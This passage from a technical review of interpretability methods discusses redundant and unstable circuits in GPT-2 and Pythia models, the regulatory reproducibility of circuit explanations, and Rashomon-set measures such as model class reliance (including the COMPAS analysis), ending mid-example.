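The 96 shared edges may be important even though they are few. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves 93% of the second intact, yet the model then picks the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Either the second circuit depends on some of the shared edges or other parts of the network interfere with it. Chen and colleagues studied a circuit of only three edges and could find another good circuit whichever edge they removed, so none was essential. The success of such a small circuit also suggests that choosing the likelier of two names is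 an easy test.

Newer models show similar redundancy at the level of neurons. Yavuz asked small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their values from the one-step question ("which country?") made most models give the intermediate answer, France, instead of the final one, Paris. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

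Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident in its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was more confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. Altering these groups changes the answer, but that doesn't show they could produce it alone, so they are not circuits in the strict sense.

### Different circuits, similar performance

A deliberate search shows that alternative circuits exist, and the evidence suggests that the usual procedure does not always find the same circuit either. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that using different examples of the same behaviour can yield a substantially different circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that differ in this way also behave differently.

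Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which only the frequency of the words varies. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and must predict the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, and added a control condition that samples from all four bands in proportion to frequency. In each of five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted three circuits for each of the five conditions, for a total of 75.

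The extraction program, ACDC, considers the edges one at a time. It replaces the signal on an edge with the signal from a corrupted input, where random words stand in for the repeated ones, leaving no pattern to copy. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC removes the edge permanently. When two routes are redundant, removing one makes the other necessary, so small differences can determine which route remains.

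| Pythia model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two circuits extracted from the same word-frequency band share under 40% of their edges, but a circuit performs almost as well on other bands as on its own. Word frequency also has little effect on a circuit's structure, since circuits from different bands overlap only one to three percentage points less than circuits extracted repeatedly from one band. Makou and colleagues call this result "phantom specialization" because someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model processes rare and common words by different mechanisms.

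They also looked for a core of edges shared across the five conditions' circuits. The edges found in all five do poorly alone, reaching only about 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model, perhaps because different extractions keep different members of a redundant set. In models above 70M, using the edges found in at least three of the circuits closes at least 99% of the accuracy gap between this strict core and the full circuit.

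Another of their measures is less convincing than it looks. They added a band's "specific" edges to the strictest core and compared the gain on that band with the gain on the others. For the 1.4B model the gains were 75.6 and 73.3 percentage points, a ratio of 97%. Makou and colleagues define specific edges as those found in only one band's circuit, but in all five models the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added every edge outside the core, including edges shared by several bands, which would help the other bands too.

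Transfer between bands is also uneven. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. That is plausible, but the circuits aren't fully interchangeable if some lose about 20 points on rarer words.

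Two further experiments support their interpretation. In the first, they copied the full model's internal activity from an input in one band to an input in another, at the position where it makes its prediction. In models of 160M and above, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, and changing the band made almost no difference. In the second, they trained small networks to either copy a word or look up a memorised answer, depending on a cue, and applied the same procedure. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, against 79% for the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks built to have them. A shorter replication on subject-verb agreement ("is" or "are") again gave circuits that differed in structure and transferred well.

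### When analysts choose different settings

Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and changed the inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) instead varied the settings an analyst has to choose. The motivation was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation that includes the system's "general logic". A circuit could supply this, but the filing would be worth little if a second competent analyst, with the same system and software, would have filed an incompatible explanation.

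Mahale used GPT-2 small and the name task, and varied seven settings: the discovery objective (how the program scores edges), the replacement for a disabled edge, the method of corrupting the inputs, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects them. Every option came from published software. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on the task and was dropped, which left 15,840 combinations.

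A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file, such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse". The first part gives the location of most of the circuit, and the second gives its size. In 52.3% of combinations, no circuit met the threshold, so there was no statement. Only 0.3% of combinations failed under comprehensiveness, a metric based on how much removing the circuit hurts, compared with 77.9% under sufficiency, which tests how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the 7,561 remaining combinations instead of the intended quarter.

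The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen combinations give different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations give statement $c$, it is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

| Comparison | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 73.2% |
| Pairs with the same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Pairs with the same circuit size, statement mentions layers only | 27.1% |
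| The same comparison for random circuits | 38.2% |

The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale regards these as contradictory, but they may be compatible, because a small circuit in the late layers could be part of a larger one that lies mostly in the early layers. When size is held fixed, the share of pairs that disagree falls to 27.1%. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about how much of the network to include, though these pairs still disagree about where the behaviour is located.

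Circuits that the software found are more stable than random circuits of the same size, so they carry information about the network. Without the control for size, the random circuits are more stable (73.2% against 67.7%). A random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every component in GPT-2 small, so all such circuits lead to the same statement.

Mahale proposes a rule for regulators. The provider lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and runs every combination. A statement is fit to file at tolerance $\alpha$ if its share of the combinations, $\pi^*$, satisfies

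$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The statement needs a share of 95%, 90% or 80% at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% respectively, but the most common one in this study had 41.1%. Even a statement with only two possible versions, meant for a person affected by a decision, reached 72.9%.

An advantage of this rule is that the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But an uninformative statement can pass. In the study, all the circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same statement, and so did random circuits of those sizes. A provider whose settings yield only large circuits could therefore pass with a share of 100%. Mahale's protocol calls for providers to break pooled results down within groups, which might reveal this problem, but also requiring a comparison with random circuits would be safer.

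The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Mahale discusses the work of Makou and colleagues and concludes that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable, even though the Pythia circuits may be. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two circuits agree with how often they would agree by chance:

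$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which both circuits are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Mahale found that two circuits agree on 60% of examples but kappa is only 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit gets wrong barely helps predict which ones the other gets wrong.

The same may be true of the Pythia circuits. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the models above 70M agree on 78% to 93% of examples, and that the circuits' average accuracy ranges from 88% to 96%. If the mistakes were unrelated, two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on $0.88^2+0.12^2=79\%$ of examples, and two that are right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. This is nearly the observed range, so kappa is probably low for these circuits too. Mahale's finding that the circuits fail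 on different examples is compatible with Makou and colleagues' finding that they perform about equally well on one another's inputs.

The circuits also differ in how well they work. In the GPT-2 study, accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, and agreement rose with circuit size. A third of the combinations produced circuits of ten edges, and pairs of these agreed on only 52% of examples. This task is usually scored by whether the circuit prefers the correct one of two names. If the study scored it that way, 51% is about what guessing would give. Two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero, which isn't evidence that they use different mechanisms.

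| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model and task | five Pythia models, copying a word | GPT-2 small, choosing a name |
| What varies | word frequency and the sample of inputs | seven analytic settings |
| Typical edge overlap | 37% to 80% | median 4% |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88% to 96%, except in the smallest model | 51% to 95% |
| Main comparison | accuracy on other conditions | the statement a provider would file |

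Different selection settings could explain why the circuits in the GPT-2 study are weaker. Makou and colleagues chose each model's pruning threshold to get small circuits whose output stays close to the full model's. Mahale admitted circuits under four metrics, and more than half of those that remained came from comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of removing a circuit. Removing a small circuit can harm performance even if that circuit cannot do the task alone.

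The discovery method also matters. Mahale used methods that estimate each edge's importance from gradients, whereas ACDC tests each edge by intervention. When Makou and colleagues tried a gradient-based method at the same circuit size, its circuits reached 15% accuracy in the 160M model and 2% in the 1.4B model, compared with 92% and 88% for ACDC. Their result may therefore hold only for circuits that perform the task well.

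The two studies also vary different things. The random seed, which picks the prompts, is the setting in Mahale's study closest to what Makou and colleagues varied. Fixing the seed lowered the flip rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so drawing different prompts did not make the statements disagree. The evaluation metric had the largest effect in Mahale's study, and Makou and colleagues did not vary it.

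The task could also matter. Copying a word may need only one mechanism, while GPT-2 may choose names in several ways. Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026), in which different sentence templates led to different circuits for the name task. However, Chen and colleagues found two GPT-2 circuits for this task that make the same correct choice on every example while sharing 4% of their edges, the same as the median pair in Mahale's study.

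The answer also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from large components, such as whole attention heads, use mostly the same parts from one example to the next but aren't specific to the task, while circuits built from single neurons are specific to the task but vary between examples. Both of the larger studies describe connections between whole components, so neither can show whether circuits that look interchangeable at that level also use the same individual neurons.

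The conflict would be easier to judge if Mahale had compared only circuits that do the task well, and had scored each pair on its full output probabilities instead of right or wrong answers. The planned run on Pythia-160M will use a model from the same family as Makou and colleagues, but keep the name task and the gradient-based methods. Another kappa near zero would therefore not show whether the difference comes from the task, the method or the weakness of the circuits.

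## How are the properties shared by all good surrogates computed?

An analyst with many equally good surrogates can look for what they have in common instead of choosing one. For example, some near-optimal trees for a lending network may split on income and others on postcode. If every tree becomes much less faithful to the network without the applicant's debts, the analyst can report that they all rely on debts, without having to decide which tree is right. To do this, the analyst chooses a measure of how much a surrogate uses an input and finds its lowest and highest values across the whole Rashomon set.

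### Scrambling an input

The usual measure is reliance, or how much a surrogate's fit worsens when one input is scrambled. To scramble $x_1$, the analyst draws two random cases, A and B, and gives the surrogate all of B's values except $x_1$, which comes from A. The analyst then compares the surrogate's output with the teacher's output for B. Averaging the error over many pairs gives the scrambled loss. Each value of $x_1$ is still realistic on its own, but it no longer carries any information about the case.

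Fisher and colleagues average over every ordered pair of different records, which for the 961 breast lesions means 922,560 pairs. None of these requires a new query, because the teacher has already labelled B. They define reliance as a ratio and mention the difference as an alternative:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{e_{\text{scrambled}}}{e_{\text{original}}},\qquad \text{difference}=e_{\text{scrambled}}-e_{\text{original}}.$$

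A ratio of 1, or a difference of 0, means the surrogate does not rely on the input. A ratio of 2 means scrambling the input doubles the loss.

The ratio breaks down when a surrogate fits a noise-free teacher perfectly, because the original loss is then zero. Fisher and colleagues assume that even the best model has some loss, which is safe for noisy outcomes but not for surrogates. Near-perfect surrogates are a problem too, as the earlier example shows. The teacher is $x_1+x_2$, the inputs have a correlation of 0.99, and the surrogate is $ax_1+bx_2$. For linear models with squared error, Dong and Rudin give a formula for the difference, which here becomes

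$$2a\,\big(1.99-0.99\,b\big),$$

where 1.99 is the covariance of $x_1$ with the teacher's output and 0.99 is its covariance with $x_2$.

| Surrogate $(a,b)$ | Loss | Reliance on $x_1$, difference | Reliance on $x_1$, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2.00 | undefined |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.0002 | 2.42 | about 12,000 |
| (2, 0) | 0.02 | 7.96 | 399 |
| (0, 2) | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

Measured by the ratio, (1.1, 0.9) relies on $x_1$ thirty times as much as (2, 0), even though (2, 0) uses only $x_1$. The ratio for (1.1, 0.9) is so large only because the loss in its denominator is so small. The difference doesn't divide by the loss, so it is the better choice for surrogates that closely match their teacher.

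### The lowest and highest reliance

Model class reliance is the range of reliance across the Rashomon set:

$$\Big[\min_{s\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}\text{reliance}(s),\ \max_{s\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}\text{reliance}(s)\Big].$$

If the minimum reliance on an input is high, every good surrogate needs that input. If the maximum is low, no good surrogate relies on it much, and an analyst could drop it with little loss of fidelity. If the minimum is low and the maximum is high, some good surrogates use the input heavily while others hardly use it. The range doesn't depend on which program fits the surrogate.

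In the correlated example, we can find the range by hand at a tolerance of 0.02, which admits every linear surrogate that explains at least 99.5% of the teacher's variance. *Partial Order in Chaos* gives a formula for the lowest and highest value of any weighted sum of the coefficients. If $w^*$ holds the best coefficients, $v$ holds the weights of the sum, and $A$ is the matrix of average products of the inputs, the limits are

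$$v^{\top}w^*\pm\sqrt{\epsilon\; v^{\top}A^{-1}v}.$$

For $a$ alone, $v=(1,0)$ and $v^{\top}A^{-1}v=1/(1-0.99^2)\approx 50.3$, so $a$ lies within $1\pm1.00$. For $a+b$, $v=(1,1)$ and $v^{\top}A^{-1}v=2/1.99\approx1.005$, so the sum lies within $2\pm0.14$. As at the earlier tolerance of 0.08, the good surrogates nearly agree on the sum but differ widely in how they divide it between $a$ and $b$.

Reliance on $x_1$ ranges from 0, at (0, 2), to 7.96, at (2, 0), and reliance on $x_2$ has the same range. So neither input, considered separately, is necessary or negligible.

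The result is different if we scramble both inputs together, as Fisher and colleagues allow, giving each case another case's whole pair. The loss then rises by $3.98\,(a+b)$, which lies between 7.40 and 8.52 for every surrogate in the set, so every good surrogate relies on the pair.

Fisher and colleagues also define a *conditional* reliance, in which cases swap their values of $x_1$ only if they have the same $x_2$. This measures how much a surrogate uses the information in $x_1$ that $x_2$ doesn't provide, and it avoids impossible combinations of inputs. If the inputs are normally distributed, the rise in loss in our example is $0.0398\,a$, which is at most 0.08 anywhere in the set. So no good surrogate gains much from this extra information in $x_1$. Computing only the reliance on each input separately would miss both findings. Exact matches on $x_2$ are rare in real data, so Fisher and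 colleagues suggest predicting $x_1$ from $x_2$ and swapping only the prediction errors, which is valid if the errors don't depend on $x_2$.

### Finding the two ends in other model classes

If a program has listed every near-optimal tree, the analyst can compute the reliance of each tree and take the lowest and highest. Other classes require optimisation, and the ratio is awkward to optimise directly. Fisher and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of the two losses. Suppose that no model in the class can bring

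$$\gamma\,e_{\text{original}}+e_{\text{scrambled}}$$

below some value $h\ge0$. Then for any model, $e_{\text{scrambled}}\ge h-\gamma\,e_{\text{original}}$. Dividing by the original loss, which is at most the limit $\ell$ for membership in the set, gives

$$\text{ratio}\ \ge\ \frac{h}{\ell}-\gamma.$$

For example, if $\gamma=2$, $h=0.5$ and the limit is 0.1, scrambling at least triples the loss of every model in the set. A binary search finds the $\gamma$ that gives the tightest bound.

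A similar search bounds the highest reliance, but it is often harder. It must favor models that do badly on scrambled inputs, so a problem that had a single minimum may have many local ones. Fisher and colleagues show that, when the loss is squared error, a program can find both the lowest and highest reliance for linear models and for kernel regression, which predicts from a case's similarity to reference cases.

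We can also quickly check whether any good surrogate can do without an input by refitting without it and seeing whether the loss stays within the tolerance. In our example, the best surrogate without $x_1$ is $1.99x_2$. Its loss of 0.0199 is just inside the tolerance of 0.02, so $x_1$ isn't necessary. If the best surrogate without an input falls outside the tolerance, every member of the set must use that input. A greedy tree program may not find the best surrogate, so a good one without the input may exist even if the program fails to find it.

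This check can't give the maximum. Refitting without $x_1$ barely changes the loss, although some surrogates in the set rely on $x_1$ completely.

### What the COMPAS score relies on

Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to estimate, from the Broward County data, how much the COMPAS score relies on race and sex. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, but it could use proxies for race. They fitted their models to the scores, not to later arrests, so the models are surrogates for COMPAS.

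The data covered 3,373 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian, and the outcome was the COMPAS score for *violent* reoffending. Fisher and colleagues classed age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony as "admissible" inputs, and race and sex as "inadmissible" ones. They used 500 defendants to set up a class of kernel regressions, fit a reference model and fix the tolerance at 10% of that model's cross-validated loss, then computed the ranges on the other 2,873. They used the ratio, which is safe here because the five inputs can't reproduce the score exactly.

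| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss after refitting without the group, relative to the full model | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex together raises the loss of any good surrogate by at most 56%, and some good surrogates don't rely on them at all. Every good surrogate relies on the other three inputs, the admissible ones, and scrambling those raises the loss by at least 77%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play "somewhere between a null role and a modest role" and matter less than the admissible inputs. The two ranges of loss increase don't overlap, but their bootstrap intervals, which allow for the limited sample, overlap slightly, between 62% and 73%.

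To draw their conclusion about COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues assume that the class contains at least one well-performing model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them, or on unmeasured stand-ins for them. They assume the same for the admissible inputs. COMPAS itself need not be a kernel regression. If these assumptions hold, COMPAS's own reliance lies within the range, apart from sampling error. Nobody can check the assumptions without access to COMPAS.

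A simulation with a known answer tested this kind of assumption. It generated outcomes from a formula with increasing curvature and analysed them with linear models. Intervals based on model class reliance covered the true reliance up to moderate curvature, where ordinary bootstrap intervals had begun to fail, but they were typically two to four times as wide. With more curvature, both failed, mainly because no good linear model had the right reliance. Larger samples generally made the errors worse, since the intervals became narrower around the wrong values.

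In the COMPAS analysis, the upper limit of 3.61 is the highest reliance that any model in the class can have, good or bad, because of the penalty on complicated models. COMPAS itself could rely on age, priors and the felony charge more than that. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of prior offences may be a proxy for race where police arrest some groups disproportionately. The "inadmissible" range does not include any influence that race has through prior offences.

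When they interpret the admissible range, they say that a true reliance below 1.77 would make such a high interval unlikely. But for race and sex they use the end of the bootstrap interval, and by that logic the figure here should be 1.62.

### What to report when good surrogates disagree

Separate ranges for each input do not show how the inputs trade off. In the correlated example, both ranges run from 0 to 7.96, but no good surrogate relies heavily on both inputs, or on neither. The *variable importance cloud* of Dong and Rudin keeps this information by plotting each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each input. Here the points form a narrow band from (0, 7.96) through (2, 2) to (7.96, 0). The downward slope means that good surrogates relying more on one input rely less on the other. With more than two inputs, Dong and Rudin draw the cloud for each pair of inputs.

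*Partial Order in Chaos* reports only statements that hold for every good model, whereas a cloud leaves the reader to judge the disagreement. The method applies to explanations of single predictions, which give each input a positive or negative contribution. It checks whether each input's contribution has the same sign in every good model. It then ranks one input above another only if every good model ranks them in that order, and leaves other pairs unranked.

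The paper's example shows how this differs from averaging and voting. It uses five small neural networks trained on data from a formula in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles, $x_3$ has a smaller effect and $x_4$ has none. The paper explains each network's prediction at a point where all four inputs are equal. In four of the networks, $x_2$ mattered more than $x_1$. In the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, $x_1$ mattered more than $x_2$.

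- Averaging the contributions gives 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, so $x_2$ appears more important.
- A majority vote gives the same order, by four to one. Averaging the ranks agrees, and the measure of consensus that goes with it scores 0.87 out of 1.
- Requiring unanimity leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked, places both above $x_3$, and drops $x_4$ because the networks disagree about its sign.

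Only the unanimous answer avoids a false claim about $x_1$ and $x_2$. The paper proves that if all good models agree on a ranking, both averaging methods also produce it, provided that the set includes every model they average. An analyst who switches from averaging to unanimity therefore makes fewer claims, none of which contradict the averaged rankings.

Requiring all good surrogates to agree can also leave very little to report. In the correlated example at a tolerance of 0.02, the weight on each input can fall just below zero, so the good surrogates don't agree on its sign. The method would then report nothing about either input, although the surrogates agree closely on the sum. In its study of 1,446 house prices, *Partial Order in Chaos* removed strongly correlated inputs before starting, because competing models were expected to rely on different ones.

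### Averaging over resampled sets

The range can change a lot with the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly and colleagues resampled a data set of 124 artificial records 500 times, and the number of near-optimal trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. For one input, model class reliance (computed here as a difference) ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that good trees can do without the input. In another it ran from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that they all rely on it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that swapping a single record can change an estimate of importance.

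Their remedy is to average. For each of $B$ resampled data sets, the program finds the Rashomon set $\mathcal R_b$ and computes the share of its members whose reliance on the input is at most $k$. It then averages these shares:

$$\widehat{RID}(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\big|\{f\in\mathcal R_b:\ \text{reliance}(f)\le k\}\big|}{|\mathcal R_b|}.$$

Each resample counts equally, however many trees its set contains. The result is a distribution of reliance values, from which an analyst can compute, for instance, the average reliance or the probability that it exceeds zero. About 738 resamples are enough to estimate any one such probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. On artificial data generated by a known process, intervals computed from a single data set contained that process's reliance 95% of the time, while each competing method almost always missed it for at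 least one input.

Averaging can support a claim that fails when all good models must agree. Donnelly and colleagues looked for genes that predict how active HIV is in infected cells. One gene, LINC00486, had a 78.4% chance of a reliance above zero, the highest of any gene, and they describe this as strong evidence that the gene is "necessary for good models". But in 96.2% of the resamples, the gene's model class reliance included zero, so at least one good tree didn't need it. The evidence supports the weaker claim that most good trees use the gene.

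Resampling matters less when the analyst can query a teacher, but the surrogates in the set still disagree, and averaging over them requires deciding how to count them. For the diagonal teacher with a single split, any cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 on either input was good enough at a tolerance of 0.01. Suppose the data record $x_1$ in steps of 0.001 but $x_2$ only in steps of 0.01. The set then has 201 splits on $x_1$ and 21 on $x_2$, so a majority vote would be 91% in favour of $x_1$ as the input the teacher decides by, only because $x_1$ was recorded more finely. Finer steps and duplicate trees have little effect on a minimum, a maximum or a statement that holds for every member.

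### Hacking intervals

The same calculation works for quantities other than reliance. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018) defines a *hacking interval* as the range of a summary statistic that a researcher could obtain by manipulating the data in ways a stated rule allows. If the interval is small, a researcher who wanted a particular answer could not have changed the result much. According to Fisher and colleagues, when the permitted choices are all models that fit about as well as a reference model, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of the statistic in the Rashomon set.

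At a tolerance of 0.02, someone who wanted to show that the teacher ignores $x_1$ could publish the surrogate with weights (0, 2), and someone who wanted to show that it relies on $x_1$ could publish (2, 0). The weight on $x_1$ can therefore range from about 0 to 2. The surrogate's output when both inputs equal 1 ranges only from 1.86 to 2.14, so nobody could distort that number much. When $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, the surrogate's output ranges from −2 to 2, although the teacher's output is 0.

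| What the analyst reports | Result for the correlated example, tolerance 0.02 |
|---|---|
| Model class reliance | 0 to 7.96 for each input |
| Variable importance cloud | a band from (0, 7.96) through (2, 2) to (7.96, 0) |
| Statements on which all agree | no sign or ranking for either input |
| Average over the set, all weights counted equally | weight 1 on each input, mean reliance about 2.5 |
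| Hacking interval | weight on $x_1$ from about 0 to 2 |

The average weights match the teacher's exactly, but only because the set is symmetric around the best surrogate, which here is the teacher. The averages alone don't show that some surrogates in the set ignore $x_1$.

### How the tolerance changes the answer

All of these results depend on the tolerance $\epsilon$. A larger $\epsilon$ can widen a range but never narrow it, and can remove unanimous statements but never add them.

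| Tolerance | Lowest fidelity admitted | Reliance on $x_1$ | Reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 99.995% | 1.62 to 2.42 | 7.90 to 8.02 |
| 0.005 | 99.87% | 0.50 to 4.49 | 7.68 to 8.24 |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 0 to 7.96 | 7.40 to 8.52 |
| 0.08 | 98.0% | about 0 to 17.88 | 6.83 to 9.09 |

The claim that every good surrogate needs $x_1$ is true at a tolerance of 0.005 but false at 0.02. The claim that every good surrogate needs the pair is true at every tolerance in the table. Reporting the range at several tolerances shows readers which claims depend on the tolerance.

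Most of the width comes from the correlation between the two inputs. Without it, reliance on $x_1$ at a tolerance of 0.02 would lie between 1.72 and 2.28. Dong and Rudin's formulas show that the width of the cloud would then grow with the square root of the tolerance.

*Partial Order in Chaos* suggests choosing the tolerance by checking how many conclusions hold in all good models. A single best model would give the sign of every contribution and the order of every pair of inputs. The paper computes the share of these statements that all good models have in common, plots it against the tolerance, and chooses a point after which the curve flattens. For the house prices, it uses an extra error of 200 dollars, which it calls negligible for houses worth 50,000 to 500,000 dollars. Even so, the good models' predictions for the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, ranged from 40,000 to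 83,000 dollars. The house had no garage, which lowered the best model's prediction, but the sign of this contribution differed among the good models, so the explanation left it out. The rule finds a tolerance at which the conclusions are fairly stable, but it doesn't show that the models within that tolerance are good enough.

For noisy data, classical statistics provides a way to set the tolerance. Fisher and colleagues note that a standard 95% confidence interval (the profile likelihood interval) is the range of values across a Rashomon set with a tolerance of about $3.84/(2n)$, where the loss is the negative log-likelihood. This tolerance is 0.002 for 961 records and 0.00002 for 100,000. It shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows because it covers only uncertainty from a limited sample, so an analyst with unlimited queries can't use it to decide how much infidelity to accept in a surrogate.

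### Neural networks

These calculations use only the *teacher*'s outputs, so the teacher can be a neural network of any size. If the surrogates are sparse trees, linear models or additive models with fixed curves, the analyst can compute the ranges exactly or bound them. *Partial Order in Chaos* also covers kernel regression and random forests.

These properties are hard to compute when the surrogate is itself a neural network, such as a sparse autoencoder. Fisher and colleagues originally called the calculation for neural networks an open problem. More recent studies, such as Apicella and colleagues (2026) and Li, Barnard and Deng (2026), examine samples of good models rather than the full set.

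A sample shows only that the range is at least as wide as the values observed. If one good network has a reliance of 5 on some input and another has a reliance of 0.1, the true maximum is at least 5 and the true minimum is at most 0.1. Sampling can therefore disprove the claim that every good surrogate needs an input, but it can't prove it, because a good network that doesn't need the input may exist but never have been trained. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder feature that appears in all 96 training runs may still be missing from an equally faithful autoencoder that this kind of training doesn't produce.

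## Does a property shared by all good surrogates belong to the network?

Not necessarily. If every near-optimal surrogate of a lending network relies on the applicant's debts, the network probably does too. But that inference needs four premises, and an analyst can usually check only some of them:

1. The program searched the whole Rashomon set, so the lowest and highest reliance it found really are the ends of the range.
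2. The class contains a surrogate that relies on the input exactly as much as the network does.
3. The tolerance admits that surrogate.
4. The input distribution covers the cases that the claim is about.

If all four hold, some member $\tilde s$ of the set has the same reliance as the network $g$, and therefore

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}\text{reliance}(s)\ \le\ \text{reliance}(\tilde s)=\text{reliance}(g)\ \le\ \max_{s\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}\text{reliance}(s).$$

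Nothing more follows. The network's value lies somewhere in the range, and the premises don't locate it any more precisely. (Reliance here is the difference, not the ratio.)

Fisher and colleagues assumed the second and third premises together for the COMPAS score. They do not guarantee that a class contains such a surrogate, and write only that "we may hope" it does.

### Was the whole set searched?

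For small trees a program can list every member of the set, so the first premise holds. For other models it usually fails. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calls listing the set generally intractable, and *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the usual substitute, a fixed number of good models. For example, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) averages explanations over ten models within three percentage points of the best accuracy, but notes that a full set could contain tens of thousands.

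Suppose 5% of the good surrogates don't use an applicant's debts. If an analyst draws ten good surrogates at random, there is about a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}\approx0.60$) that all ten use debts, and the analyst would then wrongly report that every good surrogate does.

### When every good surrogate is wrong

The second premise can fail even after a complete search. Suppose three inputs are independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the teacher is

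$$g(x)=3x_3+x_1x_2.$$

Its output is always −4, −2, 2 or 4, and flipping $x_1$ doubles or halves it every time. The surrogates are linear, $s(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$. Because the inputs and the product $x_1x_2$ are all uncorrelated, the loss is

$$L(w)=w_1^2+w_2^2+(w_3-3)^2+1.$$

The best surrogate is $3x_3$, with a loss of 1. The teacher's variance is 10, so this surrogate explains 90% of it. Any linear surrogate whose loss is within 0.01 of the best has $w_1^2+w_2^2\le0.01$, so neither $w_1$ nor $w_2$ can exceed 0.1 in size. All the good surrogates therefore wrongly suggest that the network practically ignores $x_1$ and $x_2$.

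Raising the tolerance doesn't help. In Fisher and colleagues' formula for linear models, reliance on $x_1$ depends on the covariance of $x_1$ with the teacher's output and with the other inputs. Both are zero here, so every linear surrogate has zero reliance on $x_1$, whatever its weight on $x_1$ and however poorly it fits. The teacher's reliance on $x_1$ is 2. For $x_3$, the surrogates' reliance ranges from 17.4 to 18.6, and the teacher's is 18. The second premise therefore holds for $x_3$ but not for $x_1$ within the same set, so the analyst has to defend it separately for each claim.

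In Fisher and colleagues' curved-data simulation, the linear models failed for the same reason. In every scenario, at least 95.9% of the bootstrap intervals contained the range for the class, so sampling error was not the main problem.

In this example, the missing 10% of the variance is a warning, because on every input the good surrogates are all off by about 1 in the same direction. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) discusses a related case in ordinary data, outliers whose recorded labels none of the good models can predict. It proposes correcting these points to make the models' predictions more consistent. When surrogates are fit to a network's outputs, an output that every surrogate gets wrong is still the network's real behavior, so correcting it would remove part of what the analyst wants to explain.

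### How the class produces agreement

The surrogates agreed about $x_1$ because they were all linear, and a linear model has no term in which $x_1$ matters only in combination with $x_2$. A preference for small models can produce the same agreement even in a class that can represent the teacher exactly.

A tree with eight leaves, one for each combination of the three inputs, reproduces $3x_3+x_1x_2$ perfectly. A tree with two leaves that splits only on $x_3$ has a squared error of 1. Suppose the analyst adds a penalty for each leaf and uses a tolerance of 0.05:

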